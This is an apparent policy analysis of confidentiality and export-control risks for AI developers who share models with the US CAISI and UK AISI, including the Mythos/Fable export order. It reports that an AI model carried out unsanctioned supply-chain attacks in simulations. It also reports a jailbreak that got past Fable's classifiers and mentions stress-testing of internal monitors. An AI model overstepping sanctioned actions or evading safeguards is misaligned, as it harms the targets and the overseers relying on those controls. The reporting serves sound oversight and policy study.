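CAISI tests models under unpublished agreements with individual developers. According to the NIST announcement of May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan. The agreements' stated purposes are to support information-sharing, encourage voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. Informing other parts of government is therefore one of their aims, and a developer that signs one can hardly treat all onward sharing as a leak. Outsiders can't know whether the developer may veto onward sharing, whether it is told when sharing happens, or whether a receiving agency may use the information when buying software or enforcing the law.

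The strongest statutory protection may depend on the form of these agreements. Section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code governs "cooperative research and development agreements", under which federal laboratories work with companies. It contains separate rules for what a company brings to the work and what the work produces:

- If the laboratory obtains trade secrets or confidential commercial information from its partner, it may not disclose them. This rule has no time limit.
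- If the joint research itself produces information that would have been confidential had it come from the partner, the laboratory's director "may" protect it for up to five years, including from freedom-of-information requests. The director can also choose not to.

In safety testing, this distinction means that the government must protect a developer's own account of a flaw. A flaw that CAISI's testers discover looks more like a product of the research, which the government may protect but does not have to. Contract terms could remove this difference by promising to protect both. However, NIST's announcement refers only to "agreements", so it is not certain that section 3710a applies to them.

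The Trade Secrets Act applies whatever form the agreements take. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime under the Act, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue under the Act. A company can, however, ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

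The Act has two gaps. It prohibits disclosure "not authorized by law", so the government can argue that an official who passes a secret to a colleague in another agency, as part of both their jobs, is authorized to do so. It also refers to a person "being" a federal officer or employee, so it is doubtful that the Act covers former staff. A company could still sue a former official who took its secrets to a competitor under ordinary trade-secret law. It would find it much harder to sue an agency, because the federal statute that allows trade-secret suits exempts otherwise lawful government activity.

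The public can request CAISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person" (which includes companies). In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Most of what a developer gives CAISI should easily pass this test. CAISI's own findings are less clearly protected because CAISI did not obtain them from anyone. Section 3710a or classification might still cover them. This uncertainty is probably why the associations wanted an explicit exemption in addition to this general one.

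Under a 1987 executive order, an agency that may have to release a developer's confidential commercial information in response to a request from the public must normally notify the developer first and give it a chance to object. The order gives the developer no similar right when another agency asks for the same information.

The unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 may contain better terms. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document, and in October Conner still listed access to it as an open question. A developer that has not been briefed can't check whether the framework's confidentiality terms bind the NSA or how they compare with those in its CAISI agreement.

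The order's requirements on confidentiality and use appear only in the clause under which a developer gives the government access to a covered model. A separate clause covers the earlier conversation, in which a developer asks whether a model still under development will count as covered, and it mentions no such requirements. The developer may have to reveal unreleased capabilities in that conversation, when they are most valuable to a rival. The framework could well fill this gap, and the Trade Secrets Act applies in any case, but a cautious lawyer would want to see the wording before the first meeting. Mondaq advises developers to consider what they will share, who will receive it, and whether weights and trade secrets will be adequately protected.

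### British protections

AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Two of the Act's exemptions protect commercial secrets. Section 41 covers information that AISI received from someone else and could not publish without breaking a legal duty of confidence. Section 43 covers trade secrets and anything whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests, but officials must weigh this exemption against the public interest in disclosure. British officials are not strictly required to consult a company before releasing its information, although official guidance encourages them to.

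Section 23 goes further than either. It exempts any information that came from GCHQ or another security body, directly or indirectly, or that relates to one. Officials do not have to consider the public interest or show that release would cause harm. GCHQ itself is outside the Act. Information about a test that AISI runs with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre is therefore harder for a journalist or a rival to obtain than information about a test AISI runs alone. For a developer that mainly fears publication, as the American trade associations seemed to in 2024, intelligence ties make it somewhat safer to share information with AISI.

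Intelligence ties make a developer less candid if it fears the agencies themselves, because section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows any person to disclose information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ for the purposes of any of that service's functions. The section is not limited to terrorism, despite the Act's title. The disclosure does not breach "any obligation of confidence owed by the person making the disclosure", or any other restriction on disclosure, "however imposed".

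The last phrase appears to include contracts. If AISI promised a developer in writing that it would not show a document to GCHQ, and an official showed it to GCHQ anyway to help with GCHQ's work, the developer would probably have no claim for breach of confidence. The promise could still matter, because section 19 permits disclosure but doesn't require it. AISI can choose to keep its word, and has a strong reason to if it wants access to the developer's next model. Section 20 adds some legal limits, chiefly that section 19 does not authorise disclosures that contravene data protection law. Those limits could protect logs of customers' conversations, but they would hardly ever apply to a training method or a safeguard design.

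Section 19 also allows an intelligence service to use information it obtains in connection with one of its functions for any of its others. GCHQ both protects British computer systems and gathers intelligence from foreign ones, so it may legally use information that AISI shares for defensive reasons to gather intelligence. GCHQ may have internal rules that restrict this, but section 19 does not require any.

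Section 19 predates AISI by 15 years, so developers' lawyers could have read it before their clients handed over any models. It also protects a developer's own employee who tells GCHQ about a flaw, so a company can't remove the risk by withholding information from AISI. The section may explain why companies dealing with Britain are steadily cautious, but not why their caution would change from one year to the next.

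### One weakness, from developer to security agency

Suppose a developer's staff discover, shortly before a launch, that a sequence of prompts gets past their new model's safeguards and makes it write working code for attacking hospital computers. At this point, only the company and any contractors need to know. Neither CAISI nor AISI can require the company to report the discovery. If the company reports it under a duty of confidence, it does not normally lose trade-secret protection.

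In the US, CAISI's staff can then see the report, and evaluators from other agencies taking part in the test may see it too. If the developer reported the weakness, the firmer rule in section 3710a should protect its account, as long as the section covers that type of agreement. If the developer said nothing and CAISI found the weakness itself, protection is discretionary. The law therefore gives developers a slight advantage for reporting their own flaws, but it is probably too small to affect whether they do so.

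CAISI would normally tell the developer about a weakness its testers found, because product improvements are one purpose of the agreements. Whether it must do so every time, including after classified tests, depends on the unpublished terms. It may also want to warn other companies, because the prompts that exposed the weakness might work on a rival's model. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes the centre's task as protecting the private sector from AI security risks. A strict promise of confidentiality would make it harder to warn those companies.

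In Britain, AISI's staff see the report. AISI's practice is to tell a developer about weaknesses it finds, though no statute requires it to.

The finding may next reach a security agency. If an NSA specialist took part in CAISI's test, the agency already knows about the weakness, and there is no separate handover for the developer to notice or contest. Otherwise, CAISI may pass the finding on if its agreement allows. Only the agreement's text could show whether CAISI's promises also bind an agency in another department. In Britain, AISI may give the finding to GCHQ under section 19 even if AISI received it in confidence. GCHQ may then disclose it to others where necessary for the proper discharge of its functions, which could plausibly include telling an allied agency. No published rule in either country requires anyone to inform the developer at this step.

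A journalist who asked for the same finding would almost certainly not get it. In the US, the developer would probably hear about the request and could object before any release. Developers therefore have a right to be warned about the least likely kind of disclosure, but may never learn that a finding went to an intelligence agency.

A developer can limit the danger by fixing the weakness before reporting it, but the institute then learns of it later. A contract could reduce the temptation to wait by, for instance, requiring CAISI to get the developer's consent before sharing an unfixed flaw. The existing agreements may already require this. The developers know whether they do, so they could see considerably less or more risk than outsiders who rely on the statutes.

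## Export controls: the case of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

A developer that shows the US government a powerful capability has to consider that the government might restrict it. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, are both part of the Commerce Department under Secretary Howard Lutnick. Officials could therefore use a CAISI test result to justify an export control without the result leaving the department.

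Export controls can also apply inside the US. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as exporting it to that person's home country. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a control on a model can deny access to some of the people who built it.

In June 2026 the government used export controls to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If officials acted on findings that Anthropic had shared voluntarily, the case is direct evidence that developers can be penalised for candour. If they acted on the company's public claims, another company's report or a political grudge, Anthropic could have shared nothing with CAISI and still faced the same restrictions.

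### Three days on sale

Anthropic released its first Mythos model in April to a small group of organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the group began with 12 American technology and financial firms, and Anthropic added about 40 more after consulting US security agencies.

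On 9 June Anthropic launched two models built on the same underlying system. It released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and put Fable 5 on general sale with much stronger safeguards. These included smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told officials the launch date several times and that they had not objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private firms and the company's own teams had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden cyber capabilities at once.

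Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, used prompts to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and then the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

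Accounts of the Friday differ. Officials said they had spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at the company said Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. In both accounts, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the safeguards, and the models were still online when a letter from Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

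The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users, including Americans.

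### The legal ground

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

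Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is an awkward basis for a ban that also covered British customers and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

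It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, never its weights or source code. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on huge numbers of its answers, a process called distillation. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order, and Commerce lifted it a week later.

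These doubts would not reassure a developer much, because Anthropic had taken Fable offline within five hours of receiving the letter, and a court case would have taken far longer. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences. A developer deciding what to show CAISI therefore had no assurance that several departments would have to agree on a control, and no published standard for which findings might lead to one.

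### How the order ended, and what happened to GPT-5.6

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which kept the restrictions on Fable but let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*).

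Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable went back on sale on 1 July after being unavailable for 18 to 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

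OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction. At the government's request, it limited access to its preview of GPT-5.6, which began on the day of Lutnick's second letter. OpenAI had told officials who the chosen partners were, and it called the restriction a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks. According to Transformer, the administration delayed and then approved the model, with CAISI only peripherally involved.

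The GPT-5.6 case fits a developer's fear that showing officials a model's capabilities will lead to restrictions better than the Fable case does. OpenAI showed officials what its model could do before launch, and they asked the company to hold back. But they may have been applying a general policy rather than responding to anything they learned from OpenAI. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration before release. After what had happened to Anthropic, launching GPT-5.6 without telling the government would have been a considerable risk.

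### What officials relied on

In most accounts, Amazon's report was the trigger. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told them that the company was responding to an administration request for feedback. Herrera and Nolan's sources said instead that Jassy raised the problem during a call about something else. If the administration did ask, some officials were probably already uneasy about Fable.

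The report seems a weak basis for such a drastic order. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says that all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had also shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. But Anthropic had strong reason to play the report down. Its statement on 12 June mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, while its fuller account on 30 June also mentioned the exploit code.

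Kessler gave Congress a different explanation. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. Taken at face value, his answer means that the evidence for the control came from the testing institute, which is what a cautious developer would fear.

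Transformer's reporting, by contrast, suggests that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But Politico lists Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, among the senior officials on Friday's calls, and nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, when the order was already in force.

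The two accounts don't quite contradict each other. Transformer hedges its claims, and Kessler did not say which tests he had used or that CAISI had recommended a control. He was also defending the order to sceptical members of Congress, and "our evaluation" sounds more credible than a tip from a company with its own AI business.

The little public information about CAISI's findings suggests that they did not support the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month, so outsiders can't check this against a CAISI report. Still, misrepresenting a Commerce office on the day Commerce lifted the controls would have been risky for Anthropic.

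CAISI could also have contributed by telling officials how dangerous the model would be if someone got past its safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. CAISI's tests may have helped officials reach that view. But Anthropic had itself announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so officials could have reached the same view from the company's public statements.

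### The customer list and the NSA

The best argument that voluntary disclosure was penalised concerns information unrelated to testing. Some weeks before the Fable launch, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to get Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China.

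According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the longer list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. The NSA seems to have pushed for the controls partly because of what Anthropic had told the government about its customers.

Other details make this look more like a penalty for telling the government too little and too late. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, which summarises the Post's story, reports that officials began to consider export controls after Anthropic took several days to name the added organisations. WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* names the telecommunications company as SK Telecom and reports that Anthropic ended its access as soon as the White House asked, with no threat of export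 controls at that point. SK Telecom denies any link to China.

The Post relied on anonymous officials who needed to justify an order. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* adds that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper, and that its story drew attention away from Amazon's role. These points don't make the story false, but they make it weak evidence of why the NSA acted.

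It is also unclear from published accounts where the NSA's opinion of Mythos came from. Anthropic had coordinated the April release with national security agencies, so the NSA may have formed its view partly from what the company chose to show them. If it did, Anthropic's openness with security agencies contributed to the order, even though CAISI's tests did not.

### Earlier quarrels

Officials also had reasons to distrust Anthropic that were unrelated to test results. The Defense Department wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the department applied its supply chain label, which no American business had received before. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred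 foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* dates the label to March 2026, while Just Security dates it to February.

The hostility may also have affected the testing institute. Transformer reports that people attributed Collin Burns's April removal as CAISI's director partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer.

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, denied that the June order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. He said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). Sacks had clashed with Anthropic for months, so he was not a neutral witness. But his account matches that of a source familiar with the government's thinking, who told Axios that the order would never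 have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access.

Even if hostility did not cause the order, it may have made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's explanation that the jailbreak was minor. One official faulted the company for having known a jailbreak was possible, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that possibility when it launched Fable, and most specialists believe every current model can be jailbroken.

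### What the order implies for candour

On this evidence, Anthropic's candor with CAISI was probably not the reason it lost Fable. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing a product that was already on sale. If Anthropic had refused CAISI access to the model, the researchers could still have found the same prompts and Jassy could still have made the same calls.

Amazon's role in the case even gives developers a reason to report flaws early, because after a launch thousands of outsiders look for problems and any of them might tell the government first. That reason is much weaker for findings that only the developer's staff can see, such as a worrying result during training.

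The case is better evidence that candour earned Anthropic no protection. The company had let the government test Fable's safeguards and had given notice of the launch, but it still got only a few hours' warning before losing its most important product. In the economic models of disclosure, companies are less candid when disclosure benefits them less, just as they are when it harms them more. A developer might reasonably conclude that spending staff time helping testers before launch does very little good once more senior officials are alarmed.

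Kessler's testimony may do more to discourage candour than the order did. Whatever happened in June, Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau (BIS), has now told Congress that CAISI does the assessments. He also said companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the June executive order. That gives developers a strong reason to submit their models, but also a reason to be careful about what else they disclose. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department, which would at least separate the testers from the export-control bureau.

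Within days of the order, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about future models, Nolan reported. No developer has publicly said that it withheld anything from CAISI because of what happened to Fable, though a company that had done so would be unlikely to announce it.

### Anthropic's cooperation afterwards

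Anthropic kept working with CAISI throughout. The supply chain label and Burns's removal had not stopped it from letting the government test Fable before launch, and CAISI tested the replacement safeguards while the models were offline. When the controls ended, the company promised the government more than before:

- earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help the testers
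- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- its reports on malicious users before it publishes them
- computing power and dedicated staff for joint research.

At the July hearing, a Democratic member of the committee, Ami Bera, praised the company's cooperation.

The order therefore seems to have increased the access that Anthropic offered, but the company made these promises when it badly needed the government's goodwill. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick had cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments in his letter of 26 June. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not welcome another shutdown. The promises cover models, safeguards and outside threats, but do not mention the results of Anthropic's internal tests or the logs of its own agents, which a company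 worried about export controls could most easily withhold.

Business Standard reported that in September the US administration also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI new models that US authorities had not yet reviewed. It added that Anthropic had not shared its latest version of Mythos with the institute.

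## The record of access to models, 2023 to 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting AISI test it. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which followed up a Financial Times story, Anthropic had never before excluded the institute from its pre-release evaluations. The exclusion is weak evidence that intelligence ties deter developers. AISI had by then had links to GCHQ for more than two years, and developers had mostly given the institutes more access as the security ties grew. Anthropic probably withheld Mythos 5.1 because the White House wanted it to.

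### Promises and first agreements

At the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, governments and leading developers made a non-binding agreement to work together on testing new models. In February 2024 AISI announced that it had begun testing systems before deployment, according to the dated list of posts on its website. But in April Politico reported that most of the developers had still not given AISI a model before launch, and in May the House of Commons science committee urged the government to name any company that had refused. The institute was still new and small, so developers may have doubted that its tests were worth the trouble.

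Anthropic let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, mentioned the test in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US institute. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these agreements gave the institute access to models "prior to and following their public release" but were not legally binding. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, cited the comparable British agreement of 2023 as a reason to wait and see whether the companies would deliver. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports in November and December.

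### Access after the turn to security

The British government announced AISI's new name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a Commons committee chair that the name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". AISI also stopped giving "public accountability" as a reason for evaluating models and referred instead to keeping the public "safe and secure". Politico noticed this change, and Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* relayed it. The US institute became CAISI in June 2025.

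These renamings are poor markers of when intelligence ties tightened. GCHQ's director was already on AISI's advisory board before the institute was renamed, and the former GCHQ official Adam Beaumont became its interim director seven months afterwards. The NSA gained its role in judging American models a year after CAISI was renamed. There is no public sign that any developer cut back its cooperation soon after any of these changes.

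The clearest evidence of deeper access dates from September 2025, when AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given the institute "non-public tooling and safeguard details". Testers who know how a safeguard works can look for its gaps directly instead of guessing. The same details would help an intelligence agency get round the safeguard, so a company afraid of GCHQ would be expected to guard them closely. Both companies described similar work with CAISI. OpenAI said CAISI had found a flaw that could have let an attacker take control of ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a customer's behalf. Most of this work predated Beaumont's appointment, so it doesn't show how developers reacted to him, but AISI's other ties to GCHQ were already in place.

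Access also became broader. AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament by the minister responsible for AI. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to get both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the US, three more developers had joined CAISI's programme in May. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* concluded that every major American developer now took part, but Meta was not among the five with agreements.

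The table lists the main publicly known cases. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test in the last row. The source for Gemini 3 is an MP's question to the AI minister, which appears with his reply in Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Developer | Institute | What the developer provided or withheld | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
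| June 2024 | Anthropic | AISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release | Jackson |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | US institute | Non-binding promises of access before and after release | Jackson |
| Reports of November and December 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Both | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for joint tests before release | AISI |
| September 2025 (announced) | OpenAI, Anthropic | AISI | Non-public tools and safeguard details | AISI |
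| November 2025 (published) | Anthropic | AISI | A pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI |
| Late 2025 | Google DeepMind | AISI | Gemini 3 before release, then a new research agreement | Narayan; AISI |
| April 2026 (published) | Anthropic | AISI | Claude Mythos Preview for cyber tests | AISI |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | CAISI | Agreements on pre-release access | SecureWorld |
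| May 2026 | Microsoft | AISI | A partnership on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards | AISI |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | AISI | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release | Hansard |
| July 2026 (published) | Developers not named in the summary | AISI | Internal monitors for stress-testing | AISI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | AISI | GPT-6 Astra before release | IT Pro |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | AISI | Mythos 5.1 withheld before release | IT Pro |
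| December 2026 (published) | OpenAI | AISI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards disabled | Help Net Security |

Access to models widened between the time both institutes turned to security and September 2026. The work on internal monitors, the systems a company uses to watch its own AI, is especially relevant to candour because outsiders would have had little chance of learning about the monitors' weaknesses without the companies' cooperation.

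Intelligence ties could still have discouraged developers somewhat, with other pressures outweighing the effect. Kyle said in February 2025 that the government would make the voluntary testing agreements compulsory, and companies that expect a law have a reason to cooperate before it passes. The law never came, and in late 2026 a Commons committee still counted the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Models also became more dangerous over these years, and AISI's staff grew, so developers had more to gain from its tests.

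Publication did narrow. AISI's list of posts contains no further joint report with its US counterpart on an unreleased American model between December 2024 and late October 2026. The one joint report of 2026 covers Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Developers may prefer less publication, since handing over a model is easier when the results stay private, but the public is less able to check what the testers found.

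The system cards that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks also indicate who tests what. The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer, which suggests that AISI is better at finding them. AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. However, the cards are a weak guide to CAISI's access, because Anthropic says CAISI also tested Fable's safeguards, and the company may have left out classified or confidential findings. The cards do show that developers were willing to credit AISI publicly with finding flaws in their products, despite AISI's long-standing links to GCHQ.

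### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, to approved partners in Project Glasswing. Its launch announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received access, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US developers. Anthropic did not respond to IT Pro's request for an explanation. Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's later reporting, reports that Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

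OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had already tested, two days after Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director by then, cited this example in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's latest model but wrote that it continued to get some of the world's most capable models before release. Mint quotes his claim that AISI's "trusted relationships" allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This claims less than access to every important model, since AISI could miss an upgrade such as Mythos 5.1 and still see the large advances.

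On 24 September Politico reported a likely reason for the exclusion. Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. He added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

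The request had no known legal force, but three months earlier the same administration had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market within hours. According to Enikos.gr, the companies had to choose between withholding models from AISI and displeasing the White House. The request also extended an idea already in the June executive order, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes as giving the US government an exclusive preview before any other trusted partner.

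If the policy concerned only who tested first, it is compatible with AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra, because US officials could have finished testing that model in time. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Mythos 5 was also limited to selected US organisations after a government review, yet AISI still tested it. The American review of Mythos 5.1 may have been unfinished when the model launched, or the White House may have become stricter over the summer, but no published account settles the question.

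Anthropic also has not confirmed that it withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it did, while Mint writes only that the company "appears" to have complied. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, because the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But Politico had reported what the White House asked for, and neither company confirmed keeping those models from AISI.

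The White House seems to have changed its mind within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story and said that Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately commented. LBC attributed the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The next day Narayan said in a speech that Britain had worked closely with the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said he was very confident that AISI could test the latest generation of models, but that anyone relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

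### What AISI has tested since

AISI went on publishing results about OpenAI's models throughout the autumn. On 28 September, before the reported reversal, it announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers that the target relies on.)

On 1 December AISI published the results of a test in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into "Zero Energy", the simulated network of a fictional research company. AISI gave the models a computer connected to the network, no login details, and the goal of taking administrative control of the research systems. Both models succeeded in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's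 *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

The result has three caveats: the network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off an important Windows protection, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test bears on the question of access because AISI ran the models with their safeguards disabled, which almost certainly required OpenAI's help. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review the network's security design, and this contribution was openly acknowledged. The test took place two months after AISI had published an awkward finding about one of OpenAI's models. It is unclear whether AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

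AISI plans to run further tests with other companies' models. The titles and summaries of its posts up to 26 October name no Anthropic model newer than Mythos 5, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the October reversal fully restored Anthropic's cooperation.

### Why AISI's own ties are an unlikely cause

Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in autumn 2025, when Beaumont, a former GCHQ official, was running the institute. It gave AISI the more dangerous Mythos 5 in June 2026. AISI had a different director by September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. If Beaumont's background had worried Anthropic, the company would have had more reason to hold back in autumn 2025 than in September 2026.

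AISI had the same connections to GCHQ when OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra. The request to withhold models came from the US government, and access returned when the government changed its position. No published account of the settlement mentions a change in AISI's relationship with GCHQ or a new promise about onward sharing.

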